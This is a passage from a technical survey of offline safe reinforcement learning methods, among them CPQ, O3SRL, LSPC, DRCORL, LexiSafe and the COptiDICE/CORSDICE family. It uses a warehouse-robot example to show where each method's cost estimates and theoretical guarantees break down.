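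This happens even though the long aisle is familiar from 20 trips in the log. The divergence penalises the robot for using that aisle *more often* than the dispatchers did, which has little to do with whether the effects of using it are known.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the two multipliers in BEAR-Lagrangian rose alternately, each when its own condition was violated, until the reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better but oscillated during training. Deleting the unsafe data would remove the conflict, but also high-reward steps that a good policy could reuse.

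### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the condition on divergence. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, so one test checks for both unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

**In step 1, CPQ raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.** To identify these actions, it first trains a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a state and an action into a probability distribution over a short numerical code, and the decoder rebuilds the action from the state and the code. Training pushes the codes of logged actions towards a standard normal distribution. If an action's code distribution differs from the standard normal by more than a threshold d, CPQ flags the action as out-of-distribution.

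CPQ then samples actions from the current policy, flags the unfamiliar ones, and trains the cost critic on

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q_c-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c)^2\bigr]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}[Q_c(s,a)].$$

Here 𝒯^π Q_c is the right-hand side of the Bellman backup for cost, and ν is the distribution of flagged actions. The first term fits the critic to the log, and the second pushes up the estimated cost of flagged actions. Training adjusts α to move that estimate toward 1.5κ. In the warehouse, the loading bay's estimated cost would rise from 0 to 0.15, which is over the limit. CPQ raises the estimated cost of flagged actions only, because raising it for every action the policy proposes would also make familiar, safe actions look dangerous.

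**Step 2: cut unsafe actions out of the reward backup.** Let the mask m(s, a) be 1 if an action's estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The reward critic learns to match

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[m(s',a')\,Q_r(s',a')\bigr].$$

An action that leads to an unsafe next action therefore gets no credit for any reward after that point.

**Step 3: improve the policy over what remains.** The policy maximises the same masked quantity,

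$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[m(s,a)\,Q_r(s,a)\bigr].$$

CPQ has no multiplier on cost. Xu and colleagues tried keeping one, but it worked badly because the raised costs spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. A multiplier uses the size of the estimated cost, while the mask depends only on whether that cost exceeds the limit. CPQ uses the lower estimate from two reward critics but, unlike Hu and colleagues' method, has a single cost critic.

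### Tests on three simulated robots

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, using the torque cost and the limit of 30 described earlier. Each log contained two million steps, half from a policy trained to meet that limit and half from a policy trained for reward alone, which exceeded it.

CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian while staying within the limit. The method from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, which assumes wide exploration, diverged on all three robots because of large errors in its value estimates. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder mistakenly flagging some familiar actions.

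These logs suit the method because they gave the critics plenty of evidence about safe behaviour, which few real logs would do. Half of the data came from a policy that already met the exact limit tested.

### What the theorems assume

Xu and colleagues prove two results. The first concerns step 1, and gives the learned cost as

$$\hat Q_c=Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\Bigl[\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\Bigr],$$

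where P^π describes how the policy moves between state-action pairs and the inverse adds up the effects over all later steps. With a large enough α, every flagged action gets an estimated cost of at least κ. In a problem with one step, an action that the log shows on 1% of trips and that ν always picks would have its cost raised by 50α.

The theorem assumes that every flagged action has a nonzero probability in the log, so it covers rare actions but not the loading bay, where that probability is zero and the formula would divide by it. It also assumes the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, whereas a neural network generalises between them. The inverse passes the increase in estimated cost back to earlier steps, so a familiar action also gets a higher estimate if the policy would follow it with a flagged one.

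The second theorem assumes that the error of each backup, measured on the log, is at most δ. In the limit of long training, the estimated cost is then at most κ, and the estimated reward differs from that of the best safe policy by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{g}}\Bigr)\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here ε is the cut-off that defines a rare action, and g is the lowest probability in the log of any state the policy reaches. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of √δ is at least 398,000. An error δ of 0.0001 then gives a bound of at least about 4,000, although the discounted total reward can't exceed 100 if each step's reward is at most 1.

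The bigger problem is that the safety half of the theorem concerns the *estimated* cost. In the proof, the policy only picks actions whose estimated cost is at most κ, so their average estimated cost is too. If the critic underestimates the policy's true cost, that cost can exceed κ even though the theorem holds.

### All or nothing in the warehouse

Suppose CPQ's critics are exact for the two aisles. The short aisle's cost of 0.3 exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the mask sets its score to 0, while the long aisle keeps its score of 6. Like SaFormer's check, the mask tests each action separately, so the robot always takes the long aisle and earns 1.33 less reward per trip than it would with the permitted mixture.

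The gap in reward between CPQ and the best policy grows as the limit loosens toward 0.3. At a limit of 0.29, the best policy takes the short aisle on 97% of trips and earns 9.87, but CPQ still earns 6. At 0.3, CPQ switches to the short aisle on every trip.

CPQ also gives no way to choose between actions in states where every action breaks the limit. If a worker steps out when the robot is halfway down the aisle, braking and accelerating both score 0, so training doesn't favor braking. The every-step safety critics in feasible-region methods can rank such actions by how bad the violation would be.

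A more serious failure occurs when rewards are negative. Xu and colleagues assume that they never are, which makes zero the worst possible score. Suppose the warehouse measures delay instead of profit and subtracts 14 from each reward, so the short aisle earns −4 and the long aisle −8. The best policy is unchanged, since the short aisle is still better by 4. But the mask raises the short aisle's score from −4 to 0, and the robot takes the short aisle every time, at three times the permitted cost. The loading bay also scores 0, so CPQ might send the robot there instead.

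In longer tasks, the error spreads backwards to earlier actions. An action that leads to an unsafe state avoids all the negative rewards that would have followed, so the critic learns to assign it a higher value. Negative rewards are common in practice. For example, the sepsis rewards described earlier subtract points for organ failure at each step.

The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it. The designer can set the mask to a number below any total the task can produce, or add a constant that makes every reward positive. Adding a constant works only if all episodes have the same length, because otherwise it rewards the robot for making an episode last longer.

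### Choosing the price from a short list

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that earlier methods struggle because of errors in value estimates, an unstable Lagrange multiplier, or both. Its method, CAPS, trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost. In each state, CAPS compares the policies' actions and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. The limit can therefore change without retraining.

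Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the multiplier but restrict λ to K fixed values. Their method, O3SRL, repeats three operations:

1. Pick a λ from the list at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Replace each logged reward with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), and train the policy on these rewards for a few steps with any ordinary offline method.
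3. Update the probability of the λ just used.

The update comes from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose results are known only after trying them:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\lambda)\ \propto\ P(\lambda)\,\exp\Bigl(-\eta\,\frac{\tilde V}{P(\lambda)}\Bigr).$$

Ṽ is the estimated value of the policy under the penalised reward, and η is a step size. Values of λ that give a high Ṽ lose probability. When the policy breaks the limit, a larger λ lowers Ṽ, so larger values of λ gain probability and the pressure to be safe increases. Dividing by P(λ) compensates for some values being tried less often.

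This avoids a slow and error-prone off-policy evaluation of the policy's cost in every round, but it still needs an estimate. The convergence theorem assumes that Ṽ is correct on average, and offline, Ṽ must be estimated from the same log as everything else. Apart from the error of the underlying offline method, the error in the theorem scales as √(K/T) + 1/K, where T is the number of rounds. A longer list (larger K) is more precise but takes more rounds to learn.

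Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a strict cost limit of 5 per episode. O3SRL's average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks, compared with six each for CAPS and FISOR and five for CPQ. BEAR-Lagrangian met the limit on only one task, where its reward was 0.02. On most tasks, O3SRL earned somewhat more reward with five penalty weights than with two, and using ten added little.

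On the running-drone task, one of O3SRL's three training runs produced a policy with roughly twice the allowed cost. The mean normalised cost over the three runs was 0.68, below the limit of 1, but the standard deviation was 1.18. Three non-negative numbers can have that mean and standard deviation only if two are close to zero and the third is about 2.

The range of λ values in the list also matters. The experiments used values from 0 to 5. Chemingui and colleagues argue that a bound on λ changes nothing, because a solution with a positive λ remains a solution if λ is reset to 1. The warehouse is a counterexample. Its two aisles score equally when λ is 13.3, but when λ is 5 the short aisle still scores 8.5 and the long one 6. The robot would therefore always take the short aisle, however long it trained.

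With penalty weights up to 20, the average over all rounds could approach the right mixture, and the theorem applies to that average. But the practical version keeps only the last policy to save memory. In the warehouse, that policy could be "always short" or "always long", depending on when training stops.

### Learning values only from logged actions

CPQ has to detect unfamiliar actions because its backups ask about actions that the new policy proposes. *Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, avoids the question. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of a state from the actions logged there, and uses it in the backup:

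$$Q_r(s,a)\approx r+\gamma V_r(s'),\qquad V_r=\arg\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\,w\,(Q_r(s,a)-V(s))^2\bigr].$$

The weight w is ξ when Q_r is above V and 1 − ξ when it is below, where ξ is between 0.5 and 1, so good actions count for more than bad ones. In the warehouse, the calculation leaves out the loading bay, and equal weights give the logged average of 9.2. With ξ = 0.7, V is 9.61, and as ξ approaches 1, V approaches 10, the value of the best logged action.

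Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use IQL for both reward and cost. Their method, LSPC, targets the difficulty of pursuing safety and reward at once, and separates them into two stages. In the first stage, an autoencoder like CPQ's learns to imitate the log, but each logged action has the weight

$$\exp\bigl(b\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\bigr),$$

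so actions with a lower cost than is usual for the state count for more. The constant b sets how strongly. In the second stage, LSPC freezes the decoder and trains another network to choose codes that produce high-reward actions. The codes must stay in a narrow range around zero, where the decoder's output is most typical of the safe imitation. The policy can then seek reward only among actions that the first stage made likely.

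LSPC kept its average cost within the limits on each of 28 DSRL tasks. So did FISOR, which aims for no violations, but its average reward on the nine driving tasks was 0.36, compared with 0.72 for LSPC. CPQ was also safe on the driving tasks, but its reward was close to zero.

LSPC's training does not use the cost limit. In the warehouse, the first stage would take the short aisle on 62% of trips with b = 3, on 33% with b = 6.9 and on 17% with b = 10. Only b = 6.9 uses the limit fully, and the method has no way to identify that value. On average, LSPC's costs were between 20% and 29% of the limit in each group of tasks, so it may have missed a good deal of reward that the limit allowed.

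Koirala and colleagues say that their asymmetric loss discourages underestimating cost, but the formula they print encourages it. The formula gives more weight to cases where V_c is above Q_c, which pulls V_c down. With a weight of 0.7, the warehouse's estimate is 0.19, below the logged average of 0.24. That estimate is reasonable if the robot will act more safely than the log from then on, but it isn't cautious.

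The bound on violations assumes that the final policy is close in KL divergence to the safe imitation, and that the safe imitation is close to the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of up to 1 per step, the bound is below the largest possible cost only if both divergences are about 0.00001 or less.

Another weakness is discounting, which makes later harm count for less. With γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of 0.9 could mean one near miss around step 10 or about seven around step 200. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) extends IQL to estimate cost under the same implied policy as reward, and adds a model that reconstructs the undiscounted cost from the discounted values. The policy also takes the cost limit as an input, so the user can change it without retraining. On DSRL, C2IQL earned more reward than the methods compared with it while meeting the constraints at several limits.

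*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo et al., 2025) likewise feeds the limit to both the critics and the policy. Its method, CCAC, accepts any limit as an input but does not always stay within it. In Chemingui and colleagues' tests at a limit of 5, CCAC exceeded the limit on four of eight tasks, and on the running-car task its cost was nearly 25 times the limit.

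### A better model of the log, and a more cautious cost

A *diffusion model* trained on the log learns to turn random noise into a realistic action by removing the noise in small steps. If operators pass a pallet on different sides, the model can represent both routes instead of averaging them, but running those steps for every decision is slow.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; later published as *Don't Trade Off Safety*) introduces DRCORL, which uses the diffusion model only during training. DRCORL trains a small, fast policy π and penalises its divergence from the diffusion model μ, written D(π‖μ). In this direction, the divergence is large when the policy takes actions that aren't in the log, but small when it leaves out some that are, so the policy can commit to one side of the pallet.

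DRCORL also changes how training balances reward and cost. While the estimated cost is comfortably below the limit, training improves only the reward, and while the cost is clearly above the limit, it reduces only the cost. Inside a band around the limit, training combines the two directions of improvement, g_r and g_c. If they point more than 90° apart, it first removes from each the part that works against the other:

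$$g=\tfrac12\Bigl(g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r\Bigr).$$

This works when some change improves reward or cost without worsening the other. The warehouse policy adjusts only one number, p, and reward and cost push it in exactly opposite directions. If we ignore the pull towards the log, nothing remains after the subtraction, so p stops changing as soon as it enters the band. If the band runs from 0.08 to 0.12 and training starts from the logged share of 0.8, p falls to 0.4 and stays there, at a cost of 0.12. Unlike CPQ, DRCORL can settle on a mixture, but because it can stop at the upper edge of the band, that edge should be no higher than the real limit.

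To guard against underestimated costs, DRCORL trains several cost critics and compares the limit with

$$\bar Q_c+k\cdot\text{(standard deviation of the critics)}.$$

In the earlier warehouse example, an unlucky log with 20 near misses instead of 24 led the learner to a cost a fifth over the limit. The estimated rate from that log is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.05. If the critics' disagreement matched that error, k = 1 would raise the estimate to 0.30 and put the robot almost exactly at its limit. But critics trained on the same data may give similar estimates that are all wrong.

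The main results cover four simulated robots that must run without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit is 10. Each cell gives the normalised reward, with the normalised cost in brackets.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.99 (8.40) | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.80 (0.07) |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.95 (104.45) | 0.26 (124.05) | 0.76 (0.80) |
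| DRCORL | 0.88 (0.89) | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.74 (0.30) |

The obvious method, Q-learning with a cost estimate, fails badly here, sometimes incurring more than 100 times the allowed cost. DRCORL stays within the cost limit on all four robots with a moderate loss of reward, but the four tasks are similar, so this is a narrow test.

The theory behind DRCORL is weaker than its results. One proposition bounds the new policy's cost by the log's cost plus an amount that grows with the distance between the two. This bound cannot show that the new policy meets the limit in the warehouse, because the log's own cost there is 2.4 times the limit. The convergence proof also omits the divergence penalty, which gives the method its name. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that achieving zero violations is still difficult offline.

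### Safety first, then reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two complaints about earlier methods: that LSPC needs separate models for safety and reward, and that weighted sums of several harms are hard to tune. LexiSafe puts the aims in a strict order of priority. Each round of training first updates the policy to reduce cost, using IQL's estimates, and then updates the same policy to increase reward. The reward update still includes a penalty on cost, because it could otherwise undo what the policy had just learned about safety.

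LexiSafe's average cost was within the limit on all 12 DSRL tasks. Its average reward was slightly higher than LSPC's on the five speed-limit tasks (0.79 against 0.77) and clearly higher on the seven BulletSafetyGym tasks (0.61 against 0.54). Its average costs were also closer to the limit, at 0.65 and 0.50 on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.15 and 0.23 for LSPC.

The penalty needs a multiplier, which LexiSafe updates by

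$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\nu_\lambda(\hat C-\kappa)\},$$

where ν_λ is a step size. Here Ĉ should be the new policy's cost, but Yang and colleagues suggest computing it from a random batch of the log. That measures the cost of the old behaviour. In the warehouse, Ĉ would be about 0.24 whatever the robot had learned, so λ would keep rising and the robot would end up always taking the long aisle. With a log that averaged less than the limit, λ would fall to zero even if the new policy were dangerous. The small step size in the experiments limits the damage, but it also makes the result depend on how long training runs.

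When there are several kinds of harm, LexiSafe reduces each cost in order of priority and then raises the reward. Yang and colleagues tested this on a driving task with separate costs for crashes and speeding. Whichever cost came first, training brought it under its limit, then reduced the other, and finally raised the reward while keeping both costs under control. For comparison, they subtracted a weighted sum of the two costs from the reward and trained ordinary IQL on the result. They tried crash weights from 10 to 5,000, and none gave a satisfactory policy.

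The order of the limits matters less than the name implies. Yang and colleagues define the final policy as the one that earns the most reward among those that meet every limit, and the order doesn't change which policies meet them. If the warehouse allows one contact per 500 trips and one near miss per ten, the robot should use the short aisle on 10% of trips whichever harm has priority. Priorities affect the final policy only when no policy can meet all the limits at once, although they may also make training steadier.

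The guarantees require the log to cover everything that any policy under consideration might do. The warehouse log does not meet this condition because of the loading bay. The guarantees also require a number of samples that grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The experiments use γ = 0.995, which makes this term 1.6 billion, and it is then multiplied by the size of the network. Yang and colleagues accept that the bounds may be loose and that coverage is hard to check in practice.

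## Training by distribution correction

Q-learning methods estimate the value of each action, and the resulting policy determines how often the robot visits each state. Distribution correction instead first calculates how often each state and action should occur within the cost limit, then derives a policy that produces those frequencies.

### Choosing frequencies before actions

The *stationary distribution* of a policy, d(s, a), is the share of its steps on which the robot is in state s and takes action a. With discounting, earlier steps count for more:

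$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by its reward or cost and adding up the results gives the policy's average reward or cost per step. The CMDP therefore becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{d\ge 0}\ &\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{while keeping}\quad &\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\kappa\\ \text{and}\quad &\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}d(\bar s,\bar a)\,T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\ \text{ for every } s.\end{aligned}$$

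Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T(s | s̄, ā) is the probability of moving to s after taking action ā in state s̄. The last line is the *flow constraint*. Its left side is how often the robot is in s, and its right side adds up the ways of getting there. Without this constraint, the solution could place the robot permanently in the most rewarding state, even if the robot could not reach it.

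This is a *linear programme*, because the objective and constraints are linear in d. Standard software can solve small problems of this kind exactly. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state then gives the policy: π(a | s) = d(s, a)/Σ d(s, a′).

In the warehouse, each trip has one state and one step, so the flow constraint only requires the two shares to add up to 1. The linear programme maximises 10d(short) + 6d(long) while keeping 0.3d(short) at or below 0.1, which gives d(short) = 1/3 and d(long) = 2/3. CPQ rejects the short aisle entirely because it tests each action separately, while the linear programme applies the limit to the whole mixture.

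### Reweighting the log

Offline, the learner doesn't know T and cannot run a new policy to see how often it visits each state. It does have samples from the log's own distribution, d_D. The *correction weight* is the ratio between the two:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{d}[c]=\mathbb{E}_{d_D}[w\,c],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{d}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{d_D}[w\,r].$$

If the new policy would make a step half as common, the learner gives each logged example of it a weight of one half. The same weights work for both reward and cost.

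Short trips make up 80% of the warehouse log but should make up a third, so each short trip gets a weight of (1/3)/0.8 = 0.417 and each long trip gets (2/3)/0.2 = 3.33. With these weights, the 24 near misses count as 10 in 100 trips, so the cost is exactly 0.1. The reweighted reward is 7.33.

After reweighting, the 20 long trips make up two thirds of the evidence. If the log had only two long trips, each would have a weight of 33, and one unusual trip could dominate the estimate. The loading bay has no weight because it never appears in the log.

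*DualDICE* (2019) showed how to estimate these ratios for a given policy from logged samples, without knowing the behaviour policy. The name stands for stationary *di*stribution *c*orrection *e*stimation, and later methods in the family keep the "DICE". Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, went further and solved directly for the weights of the best policy, at first with no cost limit. They also added a penalty for departing from the log,

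$$\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\bigl[f(w(s,a))\bigr],$$

where f is a convex function that is zero at w = 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This still penalises the robot for using the long aisle more often than the dispatchers did. But it only lowers the score and does not impose a second limit, so it cannot conflict with the cost limit as the two conditions in BEAR-Lagrangian did.

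### COptiDICE's single objective

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, adds the cost limit to OptiDICE. Its derivation gives the cost limit a multiplier λ, as usual, and each state's flow constraint a multiplier ν(s). Regrouping the terms and replacing d with w · d_D gives

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\ \nu}\ \max_{w\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_{d_D}\bigl[w\,e-\alpha f(w)\bigr]+(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda(1-\gamma)\kappa,$$

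$$e(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

The multiplier ν(s) acts as the value of being in state s, so e is the gain from an action, calculated as its reward, minus a penalty for its harm, plus the change in value from the old state to the new one. The averages use only data from the log or its starting states, and no term depends on an action the new policy might take next. Q-learning does depend on such actions, which is why it has to guess the values of unfamiliar ones.

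The inner problem has a separate solution for each state and action. Setting the derivative e − αf′(w) to zero, and not letting w go negative, gives

$$w^*(s,a)=\max\Bigl(0,\ (f')^{-1}\bigl(e(s,a)/\alpha\bigr)\Bigr).$$

With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the weight is max(0, 1 + e/α). Actions with an average gain keep the weight they had in the log, better ones get more weight, and bad enough ones get none.

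Substituting w* back leaves a single function of λ and ν to minimise. When ν is a table with one entry per state, this function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. With a neural network for ν, the problem is no longer convex, but training still has a single objective. Actor-critic methods, by contrast, train a policy, its critics and λ on three different objectives.

In the warehouse with α = 1, the minimum is at λ = 23.1 and ν = 3.67. The short aisle's gain is then 10 − 0.3 × 23.1 − 3.67 = −0.58, for a weight of 0.417, and the long aisle's is 2.33, for a weight of 3.33. The penalty also makes the robot's choice of aisle change gradually with λ, whereas under the plain Lagrangian a small change in λ flipped the robot from one aisle to the other. Here the robot takes the short aisle on 38% of trips at λ = 22 and on 29% at λ = 24, so training can settle on a mixture. However,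 λ no longer equals the 13.3 units of reward lost per near miss avoided, since it must also offset the penalty for departing from the logged data.

That pull can lower reward unnecessarily when the limit is loose. At a limit of 0.29, the robot could take the short aisle on 97% of trips, but with α = 10 it would take it on only 86%.

For small problems, the final policy is computed directly from the weights. For large ones, COptiDICE trains a policy by behaviour cloning, with each logged action weighted by w*. Lee and colleagues had found in the OptiDICE paper that this works poorly when the best policy differs greatly from the one that produced the data, because few logged steps then have much weight. They instead used a procedure that trains the policy on all logged states.

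### Lucky trips and single samples

The formula for w* requires an action's average outcome, but a large log rarely contains the same state and action twice. The practical version of COptiDICE therefore uses the single outcome recorded in the log. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the objective unless the environment is deterministic.

In the warehouse, this bias produces a policy that exceeds the cost limit. If the formula uses each trip's own cost, with α = 1, clean short trips get a weight of 1.61, short trips with a near miss 0.42, and long trips 0. The reweighted cost is 0.1, which is within the limit, but a policy trained on these weights copies only short trips, so its true cost is 0.3. BC-Safe makes the same mistake of treating lucky trips as safe behaviour. Averaging the cost over the 80 short trips before applying the formula avoids the problem, but this is possible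 only because the warehouse has so few distinct actions.

### An upper bound on cost

Even without this bias, the reweighted cost comes from a finite log. COptiDICE therefore compares the limit with an upper bound on the cost, which it obtains by asking how bad the cost would look under a slightly different log:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,c]\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d_D)\le\epsilon .$$

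Here p̃ is a reweighted version of the log, and ϵ limits how far it may differ from the real one. A further condition keeps p̃ consistent with the flow constraint. The problem reduces to another single minimisation,

$$\min_{\tau\ge0,\ \chi}\ \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\bigl[\exp(g/\tau)\bigr]+\tau\epsilon,$$

$$g=w\,\bigl(c+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)\bigr)+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0),$$

where τ and χ are the multipliers for the two conditions. The worst-case log gives each sample a weight proportional to exp(g/τ), so costly samples count for more.

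The 80 short trips give a near-miss rate of 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05, so a bound two standard errors higher is 0.40. The corresponding p̃ counts each near miss as 1.33 trips and each clean short trip as 0.86, which requires an ϵ of about 0.018. At a rate of 0.40, the limit permits the short aisle on one trip in four, for a reward of 7.0 and a true cost of 0.075. The margin lowers the reward by a third of a unit per trip. If the log happened to contain only 20 near misses, the same rule would give a true cost of 0.086, compared with 0.12 without the margin.

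The bound accounts only for sampling error. If dispatchers had kept the robot out of the aisle when workers were there, and the true rate were 0.42, one trip in four would still slightly exceed the limit. The bound also doesn't correct the bias towards lucky trips, because it uses the same weights.

An earlier method, CoinDICE, computes a bound that provably holds with a chosen probability in large samples. CoinDICE recalculates w for each altered log, whereas COptiDICE keeps w fixed to save time, so the proof does not apply to COptiDICE. COptiDICE also estimates the logarithm of an average from batches of about a thousand samples, which gives a value that is too low on average. This makes the bound less conservative than intended, though Lee and colleagues report that it worked well in practice.

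The choice of ϵ matters more. In their small test problems, they set it to 0.1 divided by the number of trajectories. For 100 warehouse trips, that value would raise the estimated rate to only 0.32, an increase of less than half a standard error.

### Tests of COptiDICE

Lee and colleagues first generated 10,000 random CMDPs, each with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1. One action never had any cost, so a safe policy always existed. The logs contained between 10 and 2,000 trajectories from a policy with an average cost of either 0.09 or 0.11.

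When the logged policy was safe, computing a policy from a model fitted to the log led to severe violations on small datasets, because that policy exploited actions whose effects were poorly known. Staying close to the log reduced the violations, and adding the upper bound reduced them much further. When the logged policy broke the limit, staying close to it made violations worse. Only COptiDICE with the bound generally met the limit, though it earned somewhat less reward on the smallest logs.

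An average cost of 0.11 is only 10% above the limit, whereas the warehouse log's average cost is 140% above it. The researchers also varied the limit from 0.08 to 0.12 and mixed data from safe and unsafe policies in one log, and got similar results. When the log showed only one action in each state, no method could improve on the logged behavior.

The second set of tests used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. In the main tests, 80% of the logged trajectories met the limit. Behaviour cloning was generally safe but earned little reward. COptiDICE without the bound often broke the limit. The full method was more reliably safe, and it earned much more reward than cloning. On the two-legged walker, it kept its advantage when only 50% or 20% of the trajectories were safe.

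The comparison with Q-learning in these tests is weaker than it looks because the baseline adjusted λ using its cost critic's average over the *logged* actions. LexiSafe's update has the same fault.

### How a faster update broke the cost estimate

OptiDICE performs worse than Q-learning on large problems. One difficulty is that ν appears twice in the gain e, once for the current state and once for the next, and changing the network to improve one value can worsen the other. Researchers therefore adopted the *semi-gradient* update from Q-learning, which treats the next state's value as a fixed target and adjusts only the current state's value.

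Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple version called SemiDICE. It learns a critic Q(s, a) by fitting r + γν(s′), then learns ν by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\Bigl[\nu(s)+\alpha f_0^*\Bigl(\tfrac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where f₀*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. The critic averages over outcomes, which removes the bias towards lucky trips. On nine standard datasets without a cost limit, SemiDICE averaged a score of 75 and OptiDICE 49, though both used one fixed value of α that may have suited OptiDICE badly.

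The improvement comes at a price. In the original objective, setting the derivative with respect to ν(s) to zero gives the flow constraint. In SemiDICE, it gives

$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=1\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The weights now average 1 within each state, so every state keeps the frequency it had in the log. SemiDICE learns a *policy correction*, π(a | s)/π_β(a | s), which describes how the choice of action changes in a given state, but not how those choices change which states the robot reaches.

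For example, suppose the warehouse log splits each trip into two steps: the robot chooses an aisle at a junction, then drives through it. The log records the cost of any near miss at the second step. Inside the aisle the robot can only drive on, so the policy correction there is 1. The estimated cost is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.24 per trip, but the true cost is 0.10 for a robot that takes the short aisle one trip in three. If the log recorded the near-miss cost at the junction instead, the estimate would be correct, because every trip passes through the junction under any policy.

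Training cannot correct this error. With a limit of 0.1, the estimate stays above the limit whatever the robot does, so λ keeps rising until the robot always takes the long aisle. With a limit of 0.25, the estimate is always below the limit, so λ falls to zero and, if the penalty is weak, the robot always takes the short aisle at a cost of 0.3.

Kim and colleagues checked the theory on 300 random problems with 30 states each. OptiDICE satisfied the flow constraint, while SemiDICE satisfied the condition for a policy correction instead. They then used the policy correction alone to estimate the total rewards of SemiDICE policies for three simulated robots. The typical error was 88 to 112, compared with 9 to 26 after their repair.

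Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, independently found the same flaw, but they disagree with Kim and colleagues about whether a policy correction is a good basis for the policy itself. Xu and colleagues object that it teaches the robot actions for states that a good policy would never visit, and that a neural network may generalize those actions to states that matter. Their method repeatedly drops logged steps with zero weight and trains on the rest. Kim and colleagues see an advantage in covering every logged state, because OptiDICE can give every action in a state zero weight and leave the robot with no defined action there. For safety, Kim and colleagues' point seems stronger, because a robot pushed off its usual route still has to do something.

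### CORSDICE's repair

Kim and colleagues keep SemiDICE for learning the policy and repair only the cost estimate. Their method, CORSDICE, writes the full weight as a product,

$$w(s,a)=w(s)\,w(a\mid s),$$

where w(a | s) is the policy correction and w(s) is how much more or less often the new policy visits the state. Once w(a | s) is known, the flow constraint determines w(s):

$$w(s)\,d_D(s)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}d_D(\bar s,\bar a)\,w(\bar a\mid\bar s)\,w(\bar s)\,T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a).$$

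In the two-step warehouse, the policy correction for choosing the short aisle is 0.417, so the robot enters that aisle 0.417 times as often as in the log. The estimated cost becomes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.417 = 0.10, which is correct.

Training repeats four operations:

1. Update SemiDICE on the penalised reward r − λc.
2. Estimate w(s) from the resulting policy correction.
3. Estimate the policy's cost with the full weight, and raise or lower λ.
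4. Train the policy by behaviour cloning, weighted by w(a | s).

The second operation again involves averages inside a curved function, so single samples would bias it. An extra network learns those averages first.

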